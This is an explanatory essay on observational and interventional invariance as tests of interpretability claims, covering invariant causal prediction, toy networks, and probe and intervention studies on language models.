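# Observational and interventional invariance as tests of explanations of model internals

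## What are the two kinds of invariance?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Many findings in the field are claims that some internal state of the network causes part of its behaviour. For example, a researcher might claim that activity along one direction inside a language model makes the model refuse harmful requests. These claims are hard to check because a large network has many internal states that correlate with a behaviour without contributing to it.

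An explanation that holds only for the prompts on which it was found has little value, so researchers can test it by changing the prompts and checking what stays the same. Observational invariance means that the internal state still predicts the output as well as it did before. Interventional invariance means that changing the internal state still produces the same change in the output. The use of stable predictions to find causes comes from statistics, where *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned it into a method called invariant causal prediction. It is debatable which invariance is better evidence about a network.

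### Reading a network and changing it

After training, a neural network is a chain of fixed functions. The first function takes the input, each later function takes the result of the one before it, and the last gives the output. The intermediate values are the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as a(0) and each later layer as a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)). Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds that nothing inside the network is random once the input is given, so activations vary only because inputs do. Any average over a network's behaviour is therefore an average over some collection of inputs, and it may change if the inputs are different.

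A prompt set is a collection of inputs from one distribution. The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". One prompt set consists of fifteen such templates filled with random names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues made another by putting three unrelated names into the same templates, so that no name is the obvious answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds variants in which the correct name can appear more than once. The task is much the same in these variants, but the prompts differ in ways that might affect the network's internal computation.

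Researchers measure behaviour with an output score, which is a single number for each run. Wang and colleagues mostly used the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the network gives a candidate next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of the right name was only 49%, so the same behaviour can look nearly perfect or middling depending on the score.

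Researchers have one main way of reading activations and three main ways of changing them:

- A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read some property off the activations, such as which name the sentence repeats. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, define the common regression version as f̂ = Wᵀa + b: multiply the activations a by fitted weights W, add a constant b, and get an estimate f̂ of the property. The network runs exactly as it would have done anyway.
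- Patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. One can run the Mary-and-John sentence, swap in the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) from a sentence with other names, let the later layers recompute, and see how far the logit difference falls.
- Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher sets its output to zero, to its mean, or to a value from a random input.
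- Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation. In the names task, one might add a vector that is supposed to favour whichever name came first.

Ablation results depend on what replaces the original activations. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zeros, perhaps because later layers rely on the average activation as a baseline. They switched to mean activations, averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved what those prompts share, including the repetition of one name, which the model needs for the task. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output score and the reference distribution among the choices that affect ablation results and that researchers often don't state.

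### A toy network

A very small network is enough to show both definitions at work. Its inputs carry two features, u and v, each either 0 or 1. One can think of u as the property that the right answer depends on, and of v as some quirk of wording that often comes along with it. The network has two activations side by side, h1 = u and h2 = v, and its output score is

Y = 2·h1.

So h2 holds a copy of v, but the output doesn't depend on it. A researcher who doesn't have the formula sees only h1, h2 and Y, on inputs from three prompt sets. In set A, u is 1 in half of inputs and v always equals u. In set B, u is 1 in 80% of inputs and v also always equals u. In set C, u and v are independent, and each is 1 in half of inputs.

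| Prompt set | Mean Y when h1 is 0, and when it is 1 | Mean Y when h2 is 0, and when it is 1 | Effect on Y of moving h1 from 0 to 1 | Effect on Y of moving h2 from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

### Observational invariance

Take an activation H and an output score Y. H is observationally invariant over a group of prompt sets if, for any two sets i and j in the group and any value h that H takes in both,

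E[Y | H = h, set i] = E[Y | H = h, set j].

E is the average, and the bar means "given that". The condition holds if the inputs on which the activation had the value h have the same average score whichever prompt set they came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) states essentially this condition for a different purpose, training classifiers that keep working on new data. Its "environments" correspond to prompt sets.

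In the toy network, h1 passes the test because the average scores for its two values are 0 and 2 in every set. h2 also passes if we check only sets A and B, where it predicts the output without error even though the prompts differ. It fails in set C, where half the inputs with h2 = 1 have u = 1 and score 2, and the other half score 0, for an average of 1. The inputs with h2 = 0 also average 1, so h2 carries no information about Y in this set. The network is the same in B and C, but the relationship between v and u, which is a property of the prompts, is different.

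Someone who mixed equal numbers of inputs from the three sets could easily miss this. In the mixture, the average score is about 1.7 when h2 is 1 and about 0.4 when h2 is 0, so h2 looks like a decent predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same complaint about shuffling data before training, because it discards information about which relations hold everywhere and which hold only in some places.

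Observational invariance requires more than H and Y staying correlated. Suppose u is 1 half the time in two new prompt sets, and v matches u in 90% of the inputs in one set and 70% in the other. Then h2 and Y are positively correlated in both (0.8 and 0.4), and a researcher could truthfully report that the correlation held up when the prompts changed. But the average score for h2 = 1 is 1.8 in one set and 1.4 in the other, so h2 fails the test of observational invariance. In an everyday example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another show green pasture, so "cow" and "green background" are strongly associated in both countries, but to different degrees. They treat this difference as the sign of a spurious relation.

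The definition doesn't require the activation to be equally common everywhere. In set B, h1 is 1 in 80% of inputs instead of half, and the average score rises from 1 to 1.6, but the score for each value of h1 stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that requiring equal frequency would be a mistake, since a true cause can become more or less frequent from one setting to the next.

The condition also has a loophole, because it compares only values "that H takes in both". An activation that is always 0 in one prompt set and always 1 in another has no shared values to compare, so it passes by default. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) compares environments two at a time, on the values each pair shares, so a value still counts if it is missing from a third environment. That is the sensible way to read the condition, but it doesn't help when a pair shares no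 values. A pass means little unless the activation takes the same range of values in each prompt set.

### Interventional invariance

For the other definition, write Y(H := h) for the score when a researcher runs the network on some input, holds H at the value h, and lets everything downstream carry on as usual. H is interventionally invariant over a group of prompt sets if the average over inputs

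E[Y(H := h′) − Y(H := h)]

is the same number in every set, and that number is not zero. The values h and h′ have to be the same in every set too.

Both terms in the difference come from the same input, so it differs from the gap between two observed averages. In set A, Y is 2 higher for inputs with h2 = 1 than for inputs with h2 = 0, but those inputs also differ in u. If a researcher sets h2 to 0 by hand on an input with u = v = 1, then h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, a combination that never occurs in A or B, and Y is still 2. The effect of h2 is zero on that input and on every other. Changing h1 from 0 to 1 moves Y from 0 to 2 on every input in either prompt set. A researcher can therefore tell h1 from h2 within set A alone by intervening, but not by observing.

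Joshi and colleagues want researchers to keep the two quantities separate in their claims, and they use refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Researchers have to intervene on the layer to get evidence that changing it changes refusal.

The effect of an intervention can also vary between input sets when the observed relation does not. If the toy network instead computes Y = 2·h1·h2, inputs in sets A and B with h1 = 1 still score 2 and those with h1 = 0 still score 0, so h1 remains observationally invariant across the two sets. But changing h1 from 0 to 1 now adds 2 only where v is 1, which raises the score by an average of 1 in set A and 1.6 in set B. So neither kind of invariance guarantees the other, even in a network with two activations.

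An interventional claim also needs to specify the exact intervention. Asiaee treats every interventional measurement as an average over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. One of his experiments compared a small image classifier with a pruned version that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. He swapped unit values between pairs of images, made the matching swaps in both networks, and checked whether their predictions agreed. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only about 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. So if two prompt sets get interventions of different severity, a difference in the measured effect may come entirely from the interventions.

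### Why the effect must not be zero

Without its last condition, the definition would include every activation that the network doesn't use. Setting h2 to any value changes Y by exactly zero in A, B, C, and any other prompt set. A real mechanism is unlikely to give such a stable result, so if stability were the only criterion, the best-supported explanation of the toy network's output would be an activation that has no effect on it.

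Observational invariance can also hold trivially. If every prompt set were like C, h2 would pass, because the average score would be 1 whatever the value of h2. Arjovsky and colleagues write that "not all invariances are interesting" about a similar case, in which the prediction uses no features. In practice, anyone who offers a stable prediction as evidence also claims that the activation predicts something.

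An effect of zero doesn't always mean that an activation is idle. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the usual reading, that if patching a component barely changes the score, the component isn't on a causal path between the change in the input and the change in the output. That is right for h2, but real networks can have redundant components. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are knocked out. Knocking out a working component can therefore have a smaller effect than the component's normal contribution, because another component takes over.

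Emneby and colleagues call a direction in activation space "causally inert" when swapping its value between inputs barely changes the output, and h2 is a very pure case. The names task offers a messier candidate. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 of these prompts and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many more readable features, to look for features that were more active when the model got the name wrong. The best predictor of failure was a feature labelled "cryptographic keys". It was essentially inactive except on the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. To test whether the feature was causing the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi set it to zero on the 45 prompts. Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from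 three right answers to two.

Removing this one feature didn't fix the model's difficulty with "the keys". It is too early to conclude that the feature is another h2, because at least nine others tracked failure almost as closely and the ablation left them in place. The feature's ranking also wasn't very stable. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi regenerated the prompts from five random seeds, the model did badly on "the keys" every time, but this feature was the top predictor in only one of the five.

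## What can invariant causal prediction infer, and what must it assume?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) uses data from several environments to look for the causes of one variable, called the target, among variables that might cause it, called predictors. A predictor is a direct cause if it appears in the equation that produces the target. If an environment changes other variables but not this equation, the target should still depend on its direct causes in the same way. Economists have discussed this property, under the name autonomy, since the 1940s. Peters and colleagues searched for sets of predictors whose relation to the target is the same in every environment, and used those sets to infer what the causes could be.

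### The method

In the linear version, the target Y follows

Y = μ + Xγ + ε

in every environment. X is the list of predictors, γ holds one weight for each of them, μ is a constant and ε is the error, meaning whatever the predictors leave unexplained. The direct causes are the predictors with non-zero weights. X can have a different distribution in each environment. But the weights must be the same everywhere, and the error must have the same distribution everywhere and be independent of the predictors with non-zero weights. This is stricter than observational invariance as defined above, which compares only averages. In one example from Peters and colleagues, a predictor had similar weights in two environments but still failed, because the spread of the errors differed.

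The method has three steps:

1. Sort the data by environment.
2. For every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether one set of weights and one error distribution fit all the environments.
3. Discard the sets that fail, and return only the predictors that belong to every set that passes.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The quicker one fits a single regression on a set of predictors to all the data, then checks whether the errors in each environment have the same mean and variance as those in the other environments combined. The set fails if either differs.

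Several sets of predictors usually pass, so the third step keeps only the predictors that belong to all of them. The researcher doesn't know which set is the set of direct causes, but it should be among those that pass. If it is, every predictor the third step keeps is a direct cause. If the empty set passes, which happens when the target has the same distribution in every environment, the method returns no predictors.

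The toy network from the previous section, where Y = 2·h1 and the output ignores h2, has only four sets to test.

| Predictors | Prompt sets A and B | A and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | passes | fails |
| h1 | passes | passes | passes |
| h2 | passes | fails | fails |
| h1 and h2 | passes | passes | passes |
| **Result** | nothing | nothing | h1 |

In A and B, where the two activations are always equal, {h1} and {h2} both pass. They have no member in common, so ICP returns nothing. In C the activations can differ and {h2} fails, which leaves h1 as the only activation in every passing set. ICP still needs B, where the output has a different distribution. In both A and C the output is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, so without B the empty set would pass and ICP would again return nothing.

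### What the guarantee covers

If the test rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95%, every predictor that ICP returns is a direct cause. ICP returns only the predictors shared by all the sets that pass the test, so if the set of direct causes passes, the result can't contain anything outside it. A false cause can therefore get in only if the test wrongly rejects the set of direct causes, no matter how many other sets the researcher tests.

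The guarantee doesn't cover causes that the method misses, so an empty result always satisfies it. Peters and colleagues also give confidence intervals for the weights. These combine the intervals from all the passing sets, so they tend to be wide. In their study of educational attainment among 4,739 American pupils, 13 attributes gave 8,192 possible sets, of which 1,565 passed. Only two attributes had intervals that excluded zero: the pupil's test score, and whether the father lacked a college degree.

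Their simulations show the same trade-off. Across 100 settings with 1,000 data sets each, ICP selected a false cause in no more than about 5% of data sets in any setting, while every other method tested had error rates of 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, and a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

All of this depends on the direct causes being invariant in the first place, which requires assumptions about how the environments came about.

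### Environments must not act on the target

Invariant causal prediction assumes that the equation for the target is the same in every environment. If an environment changes that equation, the target's direct causes are no longer an invariant set. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) studies environments that change only the target, where the true causes generally fail the invariance test.

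A small system from Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, helps to show what happens next. It has three variables:

X1 = N1, Y = X1 + N2, X2 = 10·Y + N3,

where the N's are independent noise with variance 1. X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of it. X2 is nevertheless much the better predictor. The best prediction of Y from both variables is (X1 + 10·X2)/101, which relies almost entirely on X2.

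Suppose that a second environment adds 1 to Y directly. With unlimited data, no set passes and ICP returns nothing. Peters and colleagues expect this whenever an environment acts on the target, provided that the data are "faithful", meaning that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so. With a few hundred samples, the outcome could be worse. The shift is easy to detect in the relation between X1 and Y, so {X1} fails, and so does the empty set. But X2 follows Y so closely that its relation to Y shifts by only about 0.005, against a scatter of about 0.1. The test would probably miss this shift, so {X2} would pass and ICP would return X2 as a cause of Y, when it is actually an effect.

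A researcher who knows which environments act on the target can drop them. If the researcher doesn't know but can safely assume there are only a few, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any set that is invariant once a small number of environments has been left out.

The same problem arises if the researcher sorts the data into environments by the target or by one of its effects. Peters and colleagues sorted the pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college, and where pupils lived was settled before anyone graduated. Sorting prompts by whether a language model answered them correctly would be a mistake, because the environments would then depend on the model's output.

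### Hidden common causes

Invariant causal prediction can reject a direct cause when an unmeasured variable affects both that cause and the outcome. Suppose a brain signal slows reactions, and tiredness, which nobody measured, both raises the signal and slows reactions in other ways. A regression of reaction time on the signal then gives the signal too much weight, because a high signal also indicates a tired person. If the signal varies more in a second environment for some unrelated reason, it indicates tiredness less reliably and its weight falls. The signal therefore fails the invariance test, even though its effect on reactions is the same in both environments.

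Hidden variables are harmless if none of them acts directly on the target. A hidden variable that does act directly on the target is also harmless if it is unrelated to the measured direct causes and no environment disturbs it or anything upstream of it, because it then behaves like part of the error term.

Peters and colleagues also describe a version of ICP that tolerates hidden common causes, as long as the environments are independent of them. It requires only that Y − Xγ have the same distribution in every environment, not that the error be independent of the predictors. But ordinary regression no longer finds the weights, so the researcher may have to search a grid of possible values, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

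Peters and colleagues prove that, if the data are faithful, every variable that standard ICP returns is a direct or indirect cause of the target, even when there is a hidden common cause. In their example, ICP misses the direct cause and returns a variable further upstream.

### Environments must differ enough

With only one environment, every set of variables passes the invariance test, including the empty set, so ICP identifies no causes. Extra environments that satisfy the other assumptions can enlarge the set of identifiable causes but never shrink it. Merging environments has the opposite effect.

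Peters and colleagues prove that certain kinds of variation are enough to identify all the direct causes in a linear system with Gaussian noise. One is a set of experiments that each fix a different predictor at a value other than its usual mean, covering every predictor. Another is a single environment in which the noise in all the predictors changes by random amounts at once. In some causal structures, even one intervention is enough if it acts on the direct cause furthest downstream and every other direct cause feeds into that one. The researcher doesn't need to know where any of these interventions took place.

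These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Peters and colleagues expect less variation to be enough in practice. But intervening on an effect of the target only rules out that effect as a cause, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others does not help.

### A test on yeast genes

The main application in the original paper uses measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary yeast as one environment and the deletion strains as another, and asked which genes affect the activity of which others.

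Peters and colleagues also used the deletions to check their predictions. To predict the effect of gene P on gene Q, they left out the strain without P and a third of the other strains, then tested the prediction on the strain without P. They also left out the strain without Q, because that deletion acts on Q itself. A prediction counted as correct if deleting P pushed the activity of Q into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. Random guesses would be right 9.2% of the time.

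It wasn't feasible to test every subset of the 6,170 genes, so they first shortlisted ten candidate causes for each target and then tested sets of up to three. They kept only results that pointed to a single cause. Eight cause-target pairs met a strict significance threshold, and six were correct. For each of four other methods, only one or two of the eight top-ranked pairs were correct.

This is good evidence that the method can find real causes in messy data, even where Peters and colleagues thought the assumptions of linearity and no hidden causes were probably false. It is weaker evidence about the exact success rate, because eight is a small number and the score was nine out of 21 when they loosened the requirement that some model fit the data reasonably well. The method also found very few of the effects. Going by the 9.2% figure, about 800,000 of the roughly nine million pairs would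 count as real, though the strict threshold and the restriction to single causes partly explain why it found so few.

### Systems that are hard to intervene on

Checks like this are rare in cognitive neuroscience, which is why Weichwald and Peters recommend invariance there. Stimulating the brain through the skull affects a broad area in ways researchers don't fully understand, and responses vary from person to person. Implanted electrodes are more precise, but ethical concerns limit their use, and it isn't always clear how a pulse of current corresponds to a change in the signal a scanner measures. If there may be hidden variables, telling apart the possible causal structures among d variables can take as many as d targeted experiments.

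Brain data vary between subjects, recording days and tasks, and Weichwald and Peters propose using these as environments. For example, alcohol might affect brain activity differently in different people, while certain brain regions affect reaction time in the same way in all of them. Researchers don't need to know which variables differ between two subjects, but they must assume that the differences don't change how those regions affect reaction time.

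A model may fail the test in this setting because it contains the wrong variables, because it is missing an important one, or because the subjects differ in the target's own mechanism. Trying other variables in the data can fix only the first problem.

The choice of variables matters because ICP takes the list of predictors as given. Weichwald and Peters give the example of total cholesterol, which adds together two kinds of lipoprotein that have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore doesn't describe a definite intervention, and studies that change the mix in different ways can reach opposite conclusions. Averaging over a brain region could similarly combine different kinds of activity.

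### When an effect passes as a cause

The set of direct causes is invariant if the assumptions hold, but an invariant set can also include variables that are not causes. In the earlier system X1 → Y → X2, if the environments change only X1, then {X1} is invariant, but so is {X1, X2}, because the environments don't change how Y produces X2. ICP correctly returns only X1, the variable that the two sets share. Someone who tested only {X1, X2} and concluded from its invariance that both variables were causes would be wrong about X2.

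ICP pays for its caution, since it can miss important variables or return nothing at all. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, make this complaint and look for the largest invariant set instead of the intersection. They also prove what that set contains when there are no hidden common causes and the data are faithful:

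- the direct causes of the target
- any direct effects of the target that no environment has disturbed, either directly or through another effect
- the other direct causes of those undisturbed effects.

In one illustration, variable 7 is an effect of the target but remains in the invariant set after three environments with interventions, because none of the three disturbed it. In general, removing all of the target's effects from the set requires disturbing every direct effect that isn't downstream of another direct effect. A researcher who doesn't already know the causal structure can't tell which variables those are.

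Gu and colleagues call the members of the largest invariant set "pragmatic direct causes", since the data contain no evidence against them. The name is reasonable if the aim is prediction, because the relation will hold as long as future environments disturb only variables that earlier ones disturbed, and including variables that aren't direct causes makes the predictions more accurate. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the "stable blanket", a set that excludes disturbed effects and anything downstream of them but can include undisturbed effects. The stable blanket predicts better than the direct causes do under two common ways an opponent might choose the next change. But the name "pragmatic direct causes" is misleading if the aim is to explain the target, because setting X2 by hand does not change Y.

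What we can infer from an invariant set therefore depends on which variables the environments disturbed. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) proves that every stable set contains a direct cause if an environment has disturbed that cause directly, and that no stable set contains a direct effect that an environment has disturbed. If no environment has disturbed a variable, we can conclude little about its causal role from its membership in one stable set. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) finds that the stable blanket gets close to the direct causes only when there are enough informative interventions.

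More environments don't always help if the target has no noise of its own. In the toy network, h1 fixes the output completely, so {h1, h2} passes however many prompt sets the researcher adds. ICP still excludes h2 because {h1} passes as well. Methods that learn a single invariant predictor lack this protection. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two features that are each 0 or 1. The label always equals the first feature, and the second matches the label more than half the time, at a rate that varies between environments. A classifier that gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.9, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 0.95, makes no mistakes in any of these environments, so it would pass as invariant even with infinitely many of them. But if the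 second feature ever took the value 3 while the first was 0, the sum would be 2.7 and the classifier would be wrong.

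## How good is stable prediction as evidence that an activation matters?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) avoids false causes by returning only the variables that every passing set shares. Interpretability researchers often take a simpler approach, in which they fit a probe, find that it predicts the behaviour, perhaps try it on new prompts, and take the result as evidence that the network uses whatever the probe reads. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an activation passes such a check without affecting the output.

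### The input as a common cause

A network computes every activation and the output from the input, so the input is always a common cause of both. In most other causal problems, a hidden common cause is only a possibility. If two features of the input tend to occur together, an activation that encodes one of them will predict an output that depends only on the other. This is how h2 predicted the toy network's output in prompt sets A and B.

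New prompts help only if they separate the two features. People who write several prompt sets for one study tend to vary only the things they have thought of. Suppose a researcher collects harmful requests about weapons, drugs and fraud, and pairs each group with harmless requests from one general collection of instructions. The harmful requests might be shorter than the harmless ones in all three sets, and an activation that tracks length would then predict refusal in every set. The researcher would report a relation that held across three prompt sets, but the second and third sets would do no more than the first to separate length from harmfulness.

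Even ideal prompts can't show that an activation is an unused copy of another. Suppose we add a third activation to the toy network, h3 = u, that no later function reads, so the output is still 2·h1. Because h3 equals h1 on every input, it predicts the output perfectly in any prompt set, but changing it doesn't affect the output. ICP wouldn't select h3, because {h1} and {h3} would both pass and the method would return neither. Someone who tested h3 alone, however, would find perfect observational invariance.

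So prediction can't, in principle, establish whether an activation matters. To find out how often it is misleading in practice, researchers have to intervene on activations that predict well and observe the effects.

### Accurate probes along unused directions

Emneby and colleagues did this in two networks where they knew what a successful intervention should do. One is a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the network has to track the probability of each hidden state, and the probes read these probabilities from its activations. The other is Meta's open language model Llama-2-7B. It was given prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", and the probes read the person's birth year from activations at the end of the name. If a direction carries the birth year, patching its value from a run on someone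 born in the 1980s into a run on someone born in the 1920s should move the predicted decade towards the 1980s.

They compared three ways of finding a direction. An unregularised probe minimises the squared error of its predictions. A ridge probe minimises the same error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of its squared weights, which keeps the weights small unless larger ones improve the predictions a lot. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction whose replacement changes the output as a proposed causal model implies, regardless of how well that direction predicts the property. The probe loss below is the average squared error in predicting the property. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the output after an intervention and the output that should have followed.

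| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

In both networks, the unregularised probe predicted best but was nearly useless for intervening. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was the same as the loss without intervening, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one DAS found (85° apart). The ridge probe's direction was 26° from the DAS direction. DAS can find effects that the network wouldn't normally produce, but here it agrees fairly well with the ridge probe, which sets its weights by prediction alone.

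The explanation is in how regression sets those weights. We can break a network's activations into directions that are uncorrelated with each other. For each of these, Emneby and colleagues show that the probe's weight is

weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

The covariance is between the activation along that direction and the property, the variance is that of the activation along the same direction, and n is the number of samples. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a direction along which the activations vary little can get a very large weight.

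For example, suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the property, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The unregularised weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction, which barely varies. If λ/n is 0.1, the penalty reduces the first weight only slightly, to about 0.45, but shrinks the second to about 0.01.

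This matters because, in a finite sample, chance alone gives even unused directions a small covariance. When Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B on 8,000 prompts, 3,976 of the 4,096 directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

Sampling noise can't explain the result on the small transformer, because the data consisted of every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by its probability. The unregularised probe still put 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction that had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues leave open why that direction covaries with the target. The activations' variance along it was around 10⁻¹⁸, so they moved by only about a billionth, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic might be responsible. If so, the example is more informative about the fragility of unregularised regression than about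 how networks store information they don't use.

Testing the probes on new data exposes the problem with the unregularised probe on Llama-2-7B but not on the small transformer. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the unregularised probe on 80% of the Llama-2-7B prompts, its loss rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the small transformer, the unregularised probe's error on held-out sequences was still about a tenth of the ridge probe's, even though interventions along its direction had no effect.

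The study tested the probe only on held-out prompts from the same distribution. It therefore shows that a probe can predict accurately from an activation that has no causal role, but not whether the probe would still predict accurately if the distribution changed. On Llama-2-7B it probably wouldn't, given how badly it did on fresh prompts of the same kind.

The success of the ridge probes also depended on interventions. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes with a range of penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. They couldn't have chosen the penalty by accuracy on the fitted data, because that always gets worse as the penalty grows. Even the chosen probe only halved the intervention loss on Llama-2-7B.

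The regularisation penalty can change which features a probe weights most heavily, even when it has almost no effect on accuracy. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, fitted logistic probes, which predict a yes-or-no label, to activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried. They also compared each probe's list of its 30 most heavily weighted features with the unregularised probe's list. With a mild penalty, 62% of the features on either list were on both, but with the strongest penalty only 7% were. If two probes predict equally well but give the most weight to different features, we can't tell from their accuracy which features the model uses.

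### Readable without being used

For their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues switched to a truth probe with no penalty to choose. They gave the model factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly with "True" or "False", and counted how often an intervention changed the answer. Removing the whole probe direction changed the answer for 18.1% of statements, so at least part of the direction had a causal role. They still had to work out which parts were responsible.

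Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe direction and once by the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would alter the output. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

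| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading about three times as much as removing features that ranked high on both rankings, but it changed the answers only half as often. The contrast was weaker on held-out statements, where removing features high on both rankings changed 12.2% of answers and removing the same number of features that only the probe ranked highly changed 8.5%.

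The 17.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose that set of features by how much each contributes to the probe's reading, allowing for how active it is, without intervening on the model or measuring the output's sensitivity. Removing these features did almost as much as removing the entire direction. So the probe did contain good information about what the model uses, and the mistake was to select features by alignment alone. Removing a feature that points in the probe's direction changes little if the feature is rarely active. Unregularised probes have a similar problem, because they put large weights on directions that barely vary. In both cases it helps to look at how much an activation varies.

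The statements covered six subjects, in affirmative and negated form, but Tiwari and colleagues pooled them and used only the deceptive instruction. They did not test whether the probe's predictions hold when the prompt set changes.

Another study from September 2026, Xun's *Lagged Coupling*, finds a gap throughout training between what probes can read from a model and what the model uses. It tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints saved during training. The study fitted probes at eight points in training, on four kinds of task, and scored them by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). By step 1,000 of about 143,000, the probes scored at least 0.98 on held-out data in all six sizes.

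Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the right answer, compared with adding random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, there was no clear difference from random. Four combinations, all within the first 2,000 training steps, showed a significant effect the wrong way, and one showed a significant effect the right way. About two of 48 comparisons should look significant by chance, so the five exceptions may not mean much.

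Some of this is unsurprising, because early in training the larger models' own answers were barely better than guesses, so whatever the probes detected could hardly have been producing right answers. The cases at the end of training are more interesting, because the answers of the three largest models then had an AUC-ROC of about 0.9 or higher, yet steering along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect.

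However, this shows only that the models don't respond to one particular direction. They may still use the information, because a probe can pick an inert direction when an effective one exists, as the birth-year example illustrates. Xun accordingly treats the result as evidence about the direction. The result also comes from a single family of models, apart from a small replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 that Xun rates as weak. The study varied the task but fitted a fresh probe for each combination of task, model and training stage, so it didn't test whether a probe fitted on one prompt set works on another.

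Ding and Zhang (2026) ran that test in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They used yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, each with a short description of the evidence. The evidence agrees with common sense in some questions and contradicts it in others, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a probe on only the commonsense questions and then left it unchanged. On 80 questions where the evidence contradicts common sense, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in every model they tested. The models' own answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

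This probe stayed accurate when the prompts changed, but it predicted the right answer, which often differs from the model's answer on these questions. Checking observational invariance with the model's answer as the output score could have revealed the problem. It is easy to miss in studies of correctness or truth, where a probe's target is a fact about the input that the model's output may not match.

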